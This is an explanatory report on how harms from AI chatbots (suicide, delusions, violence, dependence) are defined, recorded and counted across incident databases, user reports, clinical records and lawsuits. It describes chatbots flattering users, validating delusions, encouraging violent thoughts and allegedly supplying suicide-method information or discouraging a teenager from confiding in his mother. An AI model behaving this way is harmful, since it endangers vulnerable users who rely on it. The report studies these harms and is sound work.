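# Harms to users from AI chatbots: how they are counted, and how providers compare in handling and disclosing them

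## What counts as harm from a chatbot

An AI chatbot is a program that generates text in reply to ordinary language. It runs on a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text to predict which words are likely to come next. Chatbots became widely used after ChatGPT was released in 2022. *AI Chatbots* (2026), a report by the Virginia legislature's technology commission (JCOTS), cites surveys in which about half of American adults and 64% of American teenagers said they use chatbots. In one of these surveys, 14% of adults said they use them for companionship or emotional support.

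Some users have died by suicide, attacked other people or developed delusions after long exchanges with a chatbot. Families, journalists and researchers have reported many such cases, but nobody keeps a complete count. Anyone who wants to count them, or to compare the companies behind the chatbots, first has to decide which cases to include.

### The chatbot and the model behind it

General-purpose chatbots, such as ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Grok and Meta AI, take on any task. Companion chatbots, such as those of Character.AI and Replika, play a friend, partner or character. The difference is mostly in design and marketing, and users often ignore it. JCOTS cites a 2025 British survey in which teenagers' favourite "companion" was ChatGPT, and a report by the UK's AI Security Institute in which only 5% of the people who used AI for emotional support used a product marketed for companionship.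 A count limited to companion chatbots would therefore miss a large share of the relevant conversations. The type of chatbot is still worth recording, because companion chatbots did much worse than general-purpose ones in a study of replies to adolescents in crisis.

A chatbot is also more than its model. ChatGPT is a product, and GPT-5 is one of several models that have run behind it. Developers sell access to their models, so the same model can sit inside many companies' chatbots. "Provider" here means the company that offers the chatbot to the public, whether or not it built the model. Around the model a provider can put:

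- a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that the model receives before the user's first message;
- classifiers, which are smaller models that scan conversations and flag those of a given kind;
- banners that show a helpline number;
- age checks, which range from asking for a birth date to demanding an identity document;
- memory, which carries notes about the user from one conversation to the next.

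Saltz and Leibowicz (2026), in *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI, add a layer of company policy, such as rules on when to escalate a conversation. A safeguard is easily credited to the wrong layer. According to OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), ChatGPT's referrals to helplines in August 2025 came from the model's training, while separate classifiers blocked replies that broke the rules. Two chatbots built on the same model can therefore treat the same suicidal message differently, and a test of the model alone cannot show whether the chatbot would have displayed a banner.

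### The harms covered

Suicide and self-harm come first because they have received the most attention and have the clearest definitions. Saltz and Leibowicz describe a spectrum that runs from self-injury to relieve emotional pain, through a passive wish to be dead, to active thoughts, planning, intent, preparation and attempt. People move along it in both directions, sometimes within a single conversation. Self-injury without any wish to die is distinct from suicidal thoughts and behaviour, although they often occur in the same people, so a good record lists them separately.

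Violence towards others needs its own heading because the victim may never have used a chatbot. There is little evidence on how chatbots respond to violent users. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) examines the logs of 19 people who reported, or whose families reported, that chatbot use had harmed them. Users expressed violent thoughts in 82 messages. The paper gives two different figures, 17% and 33.3%, for how often the chatbot then encouraged the user. Later writers, including JCOTS, cite only the higher figure.

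A delusion is a fixed belief that persists despite contrary evidence. Mania is a state of abnormally raised mood and energy, often with very little sleep. The press calls many such cases "AI psychosis", but psychosis also includes hallucinations and disorganised thought, which most reports do not establish. Augustin, Pollak and Morrin (2026), in *Characterizing the spiral*, prefer "AI-associated delusions". They limit the term to persistent false beliefs that user and chatbot develop together over sustained interaction, excluding ordinary misplaced trust and general distress.

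Dependence and isolation are the hardest harms to define. Many people use chatbots heavily without harm, and heavy use may be a symptom of illness as well as a cause. *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, a clinical paper, treats it as equally plausible that existing illness leads people into intensive use. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) offers a workable threshold, which is signs of exclusive attachment to the model at the expense of relationships, well-being or obligations.

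Dangerous advice, for example on combining drugs or stopping a prescribed medicine, can harm users who are neither in crisis nor emotionally attached to the chatbot, even in a short conversation. Families have attributed deaths to such advice, and a count built around emotional distress will tend to miss them.

One person can fall under several of these headings. For example, a deluded user may stop taking medication and then attack a relative. OpenAI notes that its own categories overlap, so adding their figures together would count some people twice.

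### Incident and hazard

The most widely used definitions come from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. *Defining AI Incidents and Related Terms* (Perset and Aranda, 2024) defines an AI incident as an event or series of events in which the development, use or malfunction of an AI system "directly or indirectly leads to" harm. Four kinds of harm qualify, and the one that matters here is "injury or harm to the health of a person or groups of people". The other three concern critical infrastructure, legal rights, and property, communities or the environment. An AI hazard is an event that "could plausibly lead to an AI incident". An incident is serious if someone dies or suffers serious harm to health.

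According to the notes on the definition, psychological harm counts as harm to health, so a delusional episode without physical injury can be an incident. Harm from misuse also counts, whether or not the misuse was intentional, and even if the user broke the provider's terms. A near miss is classed as a hazard, not an incident. Because a series of events can form one incident, a user's decline over months of conversation qualifies, as does harm from a single reply.

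The words "leads to" are hard to apply to delusions. Augustin and colleagues found no reported case that had established a causal link between using a chatbot and developing a delusion. Read strictly, the words make the published delusion cases possible incidents, and a list that includes them should label them that way.

### How a chatbot may contribute

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. Researchers suspect that it comes from training on human ratings, because people tend to rate agreeable replies highly. In the logs that Moore and colleagues studied, more than 70% of chatbot messages showed some sign of it, but that count includes messages that merely summarised what the user had said. The 37.5% of messages in which chatbots ascribed grand significance to the user or the user's ideas are clearer evidence of sycophancy.

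*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reports a simulation in which some artificial users spiralled into false beliefs even though they weighed evidence perfectly. This happened far less often, but still happened, when the simulated users knew that the chatbot might be sycophantic. Real people are not ideal reasoners, so the simulation helps show whether flattery alone could mislead a sensible person, but not how often it does.

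The second route is that safeguards weaken in long conversations. Each time a model writes a reply, it typically receives the conversation so far, including its own earlier replies. OpenAI acknowledged in August 2025 that its safeguards "can sometimes be less reliable in long interactions". The company gave the example of a chatbot that correctly points to a helpline at the first mention of suicide but, many messages later, gives an answer that breaks its own rules. *DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026) tested the effect by replaying real conversations of 18 harmed users to current models. Failures to discourage self-harm rose from 30.0% to 41.1% when the model also received 350 earlier messages. The team picked those conversations because they were harmful, so the percentages show the effect of the earlier messages but not how often models fail in ordinary use.

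Part of the explanation may be that once a delusional theme enters a chatbot's replies, it keeps influencing later replies. *The Dynamics of Delusion* (2026), an analysis of 19 users' logs, separates four kinds of influence: user on chatbot, chatbot on user, and each on itself. The user's influence on the chatbot was strong but brief. The chatbot's influence on itself was the strongest of the four, and once it rose, it tended to stay high for a long time.

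Memory extends the problem beyond a single conversation. In the usual design, as described in *PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026), the system extracts short statements about the user from past conversations, stores them as text, and inserts them into the model's instructions at the start of each new one. Suppose one stored statement reads "the user has discovered a new law of physics". If the user starts a new conversation a week later with a neutral question about energy, the model receives the false statement along with the question and may answer as if the discovery were real. *PersistBench* calls this memory-induced sycophancy, in which stored beliefs push the model towards agreement when the question called for an objective answer.

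The evidence for this third route is weaker than for the other two. The PersistBench conversations are synthetic, and a search procedure selected them because they provoke failures. *FTA-Mem* (2026), which proposes a new memory design, lists persistent incorrect or over-interpreted memories as a risk but does not measure it. Memory can also protect people. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes short-lived "safety summaries", kept separate from ordinary memory, that let the model connect a harmless-looking request with signs of danger in an earlier conversation.

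### Injuries, warning signs and bad replies

Published figures on chatbot harm count three different things, often under the same word.

An injury is harm to a person, such as a death, a suicide attempt, an assault or a psychiatric emergency. It counts as an incident under the OECD's definition only if the chatbot helped cause it. A warning sign is anything in the conversation that suggests a user may be suicidal, deluded, manic or overly attached. A warning sign alone is not evidence that the chatbot caused the problem, because the user may have been in that state before the conversation began. A bad reply is something the chatbot wrote, such as praise for a delusion. It is a hazard if it could plausibly lead to an injury.

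Whether a reply is judged bad depends on who grades it. OpenAI's automated graders check whether a reply contains anything the company's policies disallow. Clinicians whom OpenAI asked to judge replies agreed with one another 71% to 77% of the time. Saltz and Leibowicz argue that abandoning a user in crisis may itself be a harm, so ending the conversation is not necessarily the safe choice.

OpenAI's October 2025 announcement gives two of these counts together. It estimates the share of weekly users who show warning signs, including 0.15% who show signs of suicidal planning or intent, and reports that replies short of the company's standard had fallen by 65% to 80%. It does not count injuries, and a fall in bad replies does not show that deaths fell.

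An invented case makes the gaps easier to see. Ruth, an accountant, asks a general-purpose chatbot to check a pricing formula. Over five weeks, she and the chatbot develop a theory that she has found a hidden law of markets. The chatbot praises the theory, and its memory feature stores it as fact. In the second week, after a quarrel, Ruth writes that she plans to end her life. The chatbot responds well and gives her a helpline number. She calls it, and by morning the danger has passed. By the fifth week, she is sleeping three hours a night and has resigned from her job. Her sister takes her to hospital, where a doctor diagnoses mania.

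The provider's classifier flags Ruth's message about suicide, so the provider counts her among that week's users with warning signs. The chatbot's reply was good, so it does not count as a bad reply. The classifier does not flag her weeks of talk about markets, which read like business plans, and if the provider grades only flagged conversations, nobody grades the flattery. The hospital records a case of mania but does not ask about chatbots, and no journalist hears of it. The data on chatbot harm therefore include Ruth only as a suicidal user whom the chatbot handled well, and omit the injury she suffered.

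Real chat logs are similarly uneven. All 19 people in the study by Moore and colleagues had been psychologically harmed, by their own or their families' account, and one died by suicide while messaging the chatbot. Among 391,562 messages, the team confirmed only 69 that expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm, so a search for suicidal language alone would have missed most of the harm.

Mixing different kinds of counts can change a total by several orders of magnitude. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) asked how many American conversations a year contain a bad reply, one in which a chatbot encourages suicidal thoughts or self-harm or fails to discourage them. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports, and found 12 matching entries for 2025. Six concerned individual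 people, three were safety tests, and three were composite stories, including OpenAI's statement about how many users show signs of suicidal ideation. From these entries, their software produced a harm count of between 10,014 and 110,025, compared with two for the year before. Two of the composite stories accounted for nearly all of the increase.

In a second database, run by the OECD, they counted four people harmed in 2025 after removing duplicates and composites. These were injuries that had reached the news. They also used OpenAI's percentages and figures on chatbot use to estimate that about 4 million conversations that year contained bad replies. Nobody knows how many of those conversations ended in an injury.

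## Finding and counting the cases

An injury can be counted only if someone links it to a chatbot and records the link. Relatives do this in lawsuits, journalists in news stories, users and families on a support group's website, and doctors in patients' notes. These records cover different people, and only some include the names and dates needed to tell whether two records describe the same death.

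### Court filings and news

A court complaint usually holds more detail than any other public source. It names the product, dates the events and often quotes long stretches of conversation, but it gives only one side's account. After the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old Californian, sued OpenAI over his April 2025 death, the company replied that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times. Anyone counting cases from complaints should also record the company's answer.

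Counts of lawsuits leave out families who never sue or who settle before suing. Suits may also be filed long after a death. Raine's parents sued after four months, but the family of a 13-year-old Colorado girl who died in November 2023 sued only in 2025. The most recent months will therefore tend to look safer than they were, and a fall in the latest figures is weak evidence that harm has fallen until a year or two has passed.

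News stories report some deaths that never reach a civil court, for example when police describe what they found on a phone. But Mengesha and colleagues warn that databases built on news over-represent sudden, dramatic events reported in English and under-represent slow or diffuse harm. Reporters will usually cover a death with a transcript but not a month of mania and a lost job. Press interest also changes, so the number of stories can rise even when the number of injuries does not.

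### How the AI Incident Database admits a case

The AI Incident Database relies on human editors, whose rules appear in the *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026; second version, 1 October 2026). The guide distinguishes a report, which is a source document such as an article or court filing, from an incident, which is the editors' own short account of an event. One incident can have any number of reports attached.

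*The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports* (McGregor, 2026) gave the number of reports as 6,173 in May 2026. Incident numbers stood at around 1,800 later that year, so a writer who mistook reports for incidents would more than triple the total.

To admit an incident, editors ask five questions:

1. Is there a specific event, or a traceable series of events?
2. Can they identify an AI system, even if not the exact model?
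3. Did the system help to produce the harm?
4. Was there harm, or a credible near miss?
5. Does at least one source support the essentials?

For the third question, the guide suggests asking whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the system. That works well for a car crash, but hardly anyone can answer it with confidence after a suicide. In practice, the editors record what families or journalists allege. Under the guide, the database collects publicly documented allegations and does not judge every factual claim. Inclusion in the database is therefore weak evidence that a chatbot caused a death.

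Near misses count as incidents here, whereas the OECD defines them as hazards. The guide limits near misses to cases where something outside the system prevented the harm, such as a flatmate interrupting a suicide attempt that a chatbot had encouraged. If the chatbot shows a helpline number and the user calls it, the built-in safeguard has worked and there is usually nothing to record.

When a new source concerns an event already in the database, editors attach it to the existing incident. They do not open a new one for a later lawsuit, regulator's finding or apology. A separate event involving the same system, similar causes and similar harm is a distinct incident, called a "variant". A broad campaign and one event within it may each have a record if both are useful to find, and editors then link the two.

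Editors date an incident by the event when they can, and otherwise by a lawsuit or news story. The AI Incident Database's *16-Year-Old Allegedly Received Suicide Method Guidance from ChatGPT Before Death* is dated 11 April 2025, the day Raine died, although the record was new in late August, when his parents sued. Sophie Rottenberg, a 29-year-old American, died in February 2025, but her record is dated August, the month her mother published an essay about her, so sorting the database by date places her death in the wrong half of the year.

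Some records describe no individual injury. One is the record based on OpenAI's estimates. Another, listed on the AI Incident Database's page *Vulnerable chatbot users*, which sorts incidents by who suffered the harm, covers at least 10,000 chatbots that allegedly promote eating disorders, self-harm or the sexualisation of minors. A third, on the companion chatbot Nomi, is based on outside testing. Under the current guide, editors should treat aggregate studies as "issues" rather than incidents and normally leave out failures that occur only in testing. The older records remain in the database, so anyone counting injuries has to open each record and check that it describes an injured person.

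### How the OECD monitor builds its entries

The OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor uses software for most of the work of finding and classifying cases. According to its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*, a news service called Event Registry processes more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same happening into clusters called events. An AI system then picks out the events that involve harm from AI and sorts them by country, severity, type of harm and other criteria. It labels each article an incident, a hazard or "complementary information", meaning background, and writes a reason for the label. Each entry's title and summary describe the whole cluster, and the site marks the summary as AI-generated.

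The OECD's *Event Registry data* describes a different procedure for entries from before November 2024, so if the count is higher after that date, the new procedure may be part of the reason.

Clustering by news event produces duplicate entries when the same death returns to the news. The monitor has at least three entries for Adam Raine. The OECD's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Allegedly Contributes to Teen's Suicide* (2025) dates from August, when his parents sued. *Lawsuit Filed After Teen Suicide Linked to ChatGPT Responses in California* (2025) dates from November, when OpenAI denied responsibility. *ChatGPT Linked to Teen Suicide Prompts Calls for AI Safeguards in California* (2026) dates from the following April, when his mother was campaigning for a new law. Each summary describes his death, but a reader couldn't tell from the titles alone that all three entries are about the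 same person.

The opposite error is to put many people into one entry. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Suicides and Mental Health Harms Among U.S. Youth* gathers ten articles from five days in November 2025. Two are opinion pieces, and two are the same fact-check published by two television stations. The software labelled all ten as incidents. One article reports OpenAI's estimate of how many users show signs of mania or psychosis, and the machine-written explanation treats those signs as harm done by ChatGPT.

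Another entry, the OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Psychosis, Suicides, and Mental Health Crises*, holds more than 30 articles from the last days of December 2025. Many retell a single Wall Street Journal story in Chinese, Serbian or Spanish. The entry includes an article about a job vacancy at OpenAI, a guide to connecting apps to ChatGPT, and a piece on a man in Connecticut who killed his mother and himself. The software labelled the vacancy article and the guide as background, but they stayed in the entry. A third composite, the OECD's *AI Chatbots Linked to Mental Health Harms and Suicides Among Youth*, largely overlaps with the November entry. Someone who adds up the entries could count the same teenager in an individual entry and again in each composite.

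The OECD lists a Danish study as an incident, under the title *AI Chatbots Linked to Worsening Mental Health Symptoms in Vulnerable Patients* (2026). The entry's summary refers to "54,000 Danish mental health patients", which is the number of patients whose records the researchers searched. They found possible harm in 38.

Mengesha and colleagues measured how much such entries inflate a count. They filtered the monitor for American cases of death, injury or psychological harm involving chatbots or AI-generated content. For 2025, 77 entries matched their question about suicide and self-harm, and three individual cases remained after they removed duplicates and composites. For 2024, the same process reduced eight entries to one case.

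### One episode, one incident

The remedy is to count each harmful episode as one incident, however many articles, lawsuits, hearings and settlements follow it. Whoever is counting needs to record at least who was harmed, when and where, and check each new source against those details before opening a new record. The number of people harmed belongs in a separate column, because one episode can kill several people.

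The same rule sometimes requires splitting one news event into several incidents. In November 2025, two legal groups filed wrongful-death suits against OpenAI on behalf of several families at once, and each death was a separate incident.

Five deaths show the difference merging makes. All five appear in a volunteer-edited online list of deaths linked to chatbots. The figures for the AI Incident Database come from its page *Emotionally vulnerable individuals*. The OECD's *Canadian Mother Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT's Role in Daughter's Suicide* (2026) is about the Canadian woman's death.

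| Death | Volunteer list | AI Incident Database | OECD monitor | Lawsuit over the death on the list |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sophie Rottenberg, February 2025 | 1 entry | 1 incident, 3 reports | none matched | no |
| Adam Raine, April 2025 | 1 entry | 1 incident, 9 reports | 3 entries | yes |
| Zane Shamblin, July 2025 | 1 entry | 1 incident, 1 report | none matched | yes |
| Canadian woman aged 24, 2025 | 1 entry | none matched | 1 entry | yes |
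| Boy aged 15 in Lebanon, April 2026 | 1 entry | 1 incident, 6 reports | none matched | yes |

A case marked "None matched" may still be in the database, either as part of a composite entry or under an unexpected title. Five people died, but adding up the entries in the three sources gives 13 deaths, or 28 if the AI Incident Database's reports are counted instead of its incidents.

The Canadian case also shows why machine-written details need checking. The monitor's summary places the incident in San Francisco, where OpenAI has its headquarters. Anyone counting deaths by country should check the complaint for the place of death.

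After duplicates are removed, the total still depends on which deaths qualify. A loose rule counts every death for which someone has cited a chatbot as a factor, regardless of who died. Applied to the whole volunteer list on 5 December 2026, this rule gives 41 deaths in 28 episodes. A single mass shooting in British Columbia accounts for eight of the deaths. The total also includes people whose killers allegedly used a chatbot to ask about weapons or drugs, which is very different from a chatbot encouraging a despairing user.

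A strict rule could count a death only if the person who died was the user and the list records a lawsuit claiming that the chatbot contributed. On the same day, that rule gave 12 deaths. It includes all of the five in the table except Rottenberg.

Two people applying the strict rule to the same list should get the same answer. But a lawsuit is an allegation, and whether one is filed depends on the family and the country as well as on the chatbot. Ten of the 12 people lived in the United States. The rule leaves out a Belgian man who died in 2023, although his widow shared the chat logs with journalists. It is best to publish both totals with the rule and the date, and to keep the underlying list so that others can apply a different rule.

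Neither total is an estimate of how many people have died because of chatbots. The loose one includes deaths in which the chatbot may have made no difference, and both leave out deaths not publicly connected to a chatbot. Even among public cases, a source can count some deaths several times and miss most of the others. The volunteer list has 11 American users who took their own lives in 2025, including two who also attacked other people, whereas Mengesha and colleagues were left with three individual cases from the OECD monitor.

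### Reports from users and families

People who survive, and families who do not want publicity, can report harm privately. The Human Line Project, a support group based in Montreal, collects such accounts through a form on its website. It removed identifying details and passed the responses to researchers at King's College London, whose analysis appears in Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues (2026), *Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use*.

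The team received 237 responses between August 2025 and February 2026, 137 from users and 100 from people close to a user. After it removed duplicates, blank responses and accounts with too little detail, 185 remained (95 first-hand and 90 second-hand). Two raters with clinical experience read each account and coded whether it mentioned particular symptoms, chatbot behaviours and outcomes. A third rater settled their disagreements.

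They judged that delusions were clearly present in 102 accounts, 50 of which also described the chatbot validating the person's beliefs. Isolation was the most common consequence, reported in 57% of all accounts, followed by relationship breakdown in 33% and job loss in 17%. Eleven accounts mentioned suicidal thoughts and five mentioned harm to others. Four accounts, all from relatives or others close to the user, described a death by suicide.

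How far to trust these figures depends partly on how often the two raters agreed before the third stepped in. The study reports this as Cohen's kappa, which compares the observed agreement with what chance would produce:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The raters agreed on whether delusions were present 70.8% of the time, with a kappa of 0.52, which implies that chance alone would have produced about 39% agreement. Morrin and colleagues call this agreement moderate, and suggest that brief accounts written afterwards often did not show how firmly someone held a belief. Kappa was also 0.52 for whether the chatbot had validated the beliefs, and it was 1.00 for deaths.

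High raw agreement can mislead when an outcome is rare. The raters agreed on harm to others 93.5% of the time, but kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.27, because two people who almost always answer "no" will agree about 91% of the time by chance. Kappa was also low, at 0.35, for whether the episode was the person's first mental illness, so the study's figure of 44.9% for suspected new illness is less certain than its precision implies.

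First-hand and second-hand accounts also differed in content. A previous psychiatric diagnosis appeared in 55% of first-hand accounts but 9% of second-hand ones, while isolation was 54 percentage points more common in second-hand accounts. People in the middle of a delusion may not recognise it, and relatives may write mainly about the most severe cases. The form for relatives included a direct question about whether the person had said that the AI was conscious or alive, which may help explain why belief in AI consciousness was the most common delusional theme.

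Morrin and colleagues describe the results as a preliminary signal that cannot be used to estimate how common such harm is or to determine whether chatbots caused it. The respondents chose to report harm, nobody verified their accounts or diagnoses, and they may have experienced outcomes they did not mention. Two of the researchers receive funding from OpenAI for other work, and another runs the Human Line Project.

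Removing the names also prevents anyone outside the support group from telling whether the four deaths are already among the 41 on the volunteer list. Adding them could count the same people twice, so they belong on a separate line.

### Clinical records

Hospitals see people who never sue, talk to journalists or fill in forms. Published case reports describe some of them in depth. *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions were corroborated by a chatbot*, for instance, concludes that the chatbot was one of several interacting factors and not the primary cause. Reviews that collect such reports need checking before their totals are reused. The table of cases in *Conversational Artificial Intelligence and Neuropsychiatric Risk* includes two entries that are not patients, an expert letter (Case 21) and a review of other studies (Case 22).

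Searching the records of a whole health service gives a less selective picture. Søren Dinesen Østergaard's group did this in the Central Denmark Region, which has about 1.4 million inhabitants. They searched some 10.7 million clinical notes on all 53,974 patients who had contact with the region's psychiatric services between September 2022 and June 2025. They looked for "chatbot", "ChatGPT" and 20 variant spellings, and found them in 181 notes on 126 patients. Two researchers read those notes and agreed that 38 patients showed signs of possible harm. Delusions were the main problem in 11, suicidal thoughts or self-harm in six, and eating disorders in five. The notes also described 32 patients who used chatbots in ways that seemed helpful, for example to understand their symptoms or ease loneliness.

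*New research*, Aarhus University's summary of the study, quotes Østergaard's view that the 38 cases are "only the tip of the iceberg". There is some reason to think so, because staff did not routinely ask about chatbots and the search would have missed a note that mentioned only Replika or Gemini. Østergaard also attributes part of the rise in notes that mention chatbots to greater awareness among staff. Such a note does not show what would have happened without the chatbot.

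A larger American study found a lower rate using a narrower definition. *Characterizing Artificial Intelligence Psychosis in a Large Medical Setting* (Bergson, Vassall and colleagues, 2026) covers the records of 215,712 patients who received mental health care at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Tennessee between December 2022 and April 2026. The researchers kept only patients with a diagnosed psychotic disorder whose notes mentioned AI, and removed irrelevant matches by hand. Of the 73 who remained, 28 had used a chatbot in a way that appeared to worsen their psychosis. Another 28 had delusions about AI but no documented chatbot use, and 17 had used a chatbot for ordinary purposes such as finding recipes. The two raters agreed on 86.1% of classifications, and a third settled the rest.

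The separate group for delusions about AI helps prevent overcounting, because people with psychosis have long built delusions around the technology of their time. A keyword search alone would have counted all 56 patients as cases. Of the 28 whose chatbot use appeared to worsen their psychosis, 17 were in their first psychotic episode. The raters judged that the chatbot had amplified existing symptoms in 18 of the 28 and had set off new symptoms in only three previously healthy patients.

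The headline rates were 0.070% of the Danish patients and 0.013% of those at Vanderbilt. Most of the difference arises because the Danish figure covers every kind of psychiatric harm, while the Vanderbilt figure covers only psychosis. Counting only delusions lowers the Danish rate to 0.020%. Both figures are shares of psychiatric patients and include only cases where the notes happened to mention a chatbot, so neither can be used as a rate for all chatbot users.

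Bergson and colleagues say that their figure "converges" with OpenAI's estimate that 0.07% of weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania. But the resemblance is not evidence for either number, because their figure is a share of patients over more than three years, while OpenAI's is a share of users in a single week, most of whom may never see a psychiatrist.

Both studies could find only what clinicians had written down. Ruth, the invented accountant whose doctor diagnosed mania without asking about chatbots, would appear in neither. Bergson and colleagues recommend that clinicians routinely ask patients about their AI use. If hospitals did so, the number of recorded cases would probably jump in the first year, even if no more people were being harmed.

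## Judging what part the chatbot played

One sentence in a lawsuit can be enough to add a case to a database. Judging what part the chatbot played takes more evidence, and for most deaths the public evidence is far from sufficient. The assessment starts with the quality of that evidence, then turns to the person's life before and outside the conversations.

### Grades of evidence

The weakest grade of evidence is an allegation in a complaint, which lawyers write before anyone has tested it. Repeating the allegation in other complaints adds little weight. When eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) found that the complaints shared large identical passages because the states had coordinated and used the same lawyers. An allegation that appears in all eight should therefore be counted once.

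Excerpts from the chats are stronger evidence, because they show that the chatbot wrote particular words at least once. They don't show what else it wrote, and whoever quotes them usually has a stake in which parts are chosen. They can also be ambiguous. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old from Florida, died in February 2024, moments after a Character.AI chatbot asked him to "come home", according to his mother's lawsuit. Those words are harmless on their own, but her lawyers read them in light of earlier messages about suicide.

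With full logs, a reader can check the excerpts each side selected, count how often something occurred and see who raised a subject first. But even full logs have gaps. Moore and colleagues explain that ChatGPT exports a conversation as a branching tree, with a new branch each time the user edits a message or asks for a different reply. Their software kept only one branch and dropped hidden system messages, which can influence what the chatbot writes. A log also leaves out the user's conversations on other accounts or with other chatbots, and everything that happened offline.

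The strongest grade is a finding about the chatbot's role by a coroner or court that has heard the evidence. A ruling of suicide or homicide establishes only how someone died. In a precedent involving social media, a British coroner concluded in 2022 that online content had contributed more than minimally to the death of 14-year-old Molly Russell.

Neither a judge's refusal to dismiss a case at the outset nor a settlement is a finding about the chatbot's role. When deciding whether to dismiss a case at that stage, the judge normally assumes that the alleged facts are true and asks only whether the law would then allow the claim. A settlement ends the case before anyone decides what happened.

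### Four cases

Adam Raine, the Californian 16-year-old, started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024. His parents say he was confiding suicidal thoughts to it by November. They allege that it gave him information about methods, discouraged him from talking to his mother and helped him draft a suicide note. According to their amended complaint, his use rose from a few dozen chats a day in January 2025 to a few hundred in April, the month he died.

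OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused Raine's death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) quotes the company's court filing, which cites more than 100 referrals to help and Raine's statements that he had had suicidal thoughts for several years before using the chatbot. The company also argued that he had looked for information elsewhere, that people he turned to had ignored him, and that he had broken its terms of use. In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI objected that the complaint quoted the chats selectively and said it had given the court the transcripts under seal. A later update says the family chose to keep only part of them sealed.

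Most of what the two sides say could be true at once. Even with a hundred referrals, a single reply could have made Raine's death more likely. His years of suicidal thoughts raise the chance that he would have died anyway, but they don't show that he would have, because most people who have such thoughts never die by suicide. The argument about terms of use concerns who is liable and has little to do with what caused the death.

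Setzer's mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character.AI, its founders and Google in October 2024. She alleged that her son became withdrawn within months of starting to use the app, where he formed a romantic and sexual attachment to a chatbot playing a fictional character. Google said it had no part in designing or managing the app. Character.AI expressed sorrow and argued in court that the chatbot's output was protected speech. It also told CBS News that Setzer had rewritten some of the chatbot's replies, including the most sexually graphic ones. If so, even an authentic transcript may contain words the chatbot did not write, and only the provider's edit history could show which.

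Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025) reports that the judge let most of the claims proceed and rejected the free-speech argument at that stage. Summarising part of the ruling, Tech Justice Law, which represented Garcia, accurately wrote that "we sufficiently alleged" Google's assistance to Character.AI, which remained an allegation. The parties settled in January 2026 without publishing the terms.

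In August 2025, Stein-Erik Soelberg, a 56-year-old former marketing executive, killed his 83-year-old mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself at their home in Greenwich, Connecticut. He believed she was spying on him. According to TechBriefly (2025), the complaint by Adams's estate quotes ChatGPT telling him he was "100% being monitored and targeted" and treating a blinking printer as evidence of surveillance. Soelberg had posted many of his chats online, so he chose much of the public evidence himself. The estate says OpenAI has refused to hand over the rest. Unlike Raine's parents, who had their son's phone, the estate depends on the company it is suing for the best evidence.

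OpenAI called the Greenwich deaths heartbreaking and said it would review the filings. Police reports of Soelberg's heavy drinking and suicide threats go back to 2018, long before the deaths. Fortune (2025) reports that the estate's complaint also describes him as already mentally unstable when he encountered a new version of ChatGPT "at the most dangerous possible moment", so the estate is claiming that the chatbot made an existing illness lethal.

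The estates of both the victim and the killer are suing OpenAI. Soelberg's estate sued in federal court, where OpenAI argued that the case was too similar to the state case. Courthouse News reports that a judge rejected that argument in April 2026. Hagens Berman, the law firm acting for Soelberg's estate, lists the ruling as "Motion to Dismiss Denied", which is correct but easy to misread, because the judge decided only that the federal case need not wait for the state case.

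Google faces similar claims over its chatbot, Gemini. In March 2026, Joel Gavalas sued the company over the death of his son Jonathan, a 36-year-old from Florida. He alleges that Gemini presented itself as a sentient partner, drew Jonathan into a delusion about secret missions and then encouraged his suicide. Google replied that Gemini had made clear that it was an AI and had referred Jonathan to a crisis hotline many times. As with OpenAI's 100 referrals, the timing of the referrals and what the chatbot wrote next matter more than the number.

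| Deaths | Chatbot | Strongest public evidence | Stage in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sewell Setzer, 2024 | Character.AI | Excerpts | Settled |
| Adam Raine, 2025 | ChatGPT | Excerpts chosen by each side; full transcripts are before the court | Pending |
| Suzanne Adams and Stein-Erik Soelberg, 2025 | ChatGPT | Excerpts, many posted by Soelberg | Two suits, neither tried |
| Jonathan Gavalas, 2025 | Gemini | Excerpts in the complaint | Filed in March 2026, not tried |

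None of the four has reached the top grade, partly because of court procedure. In February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) joined the Raine and Adams cases with ten others, over the objections of Raine's father and Adams's estate. It also paused all twelve until a coordinating judge took over. That judge appointed lead lawyers for the plaintiffs only in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026).

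The parties also disagree about whether ChatGPT is a product. Focal News' *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) explains that OpenAI calls it a service, which would spare the company the stricter rules of product liability. Families would have to prove causation in either case, but under product liability they would not also have to prove that OpenAI was careless.

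### Questions that decide attribution

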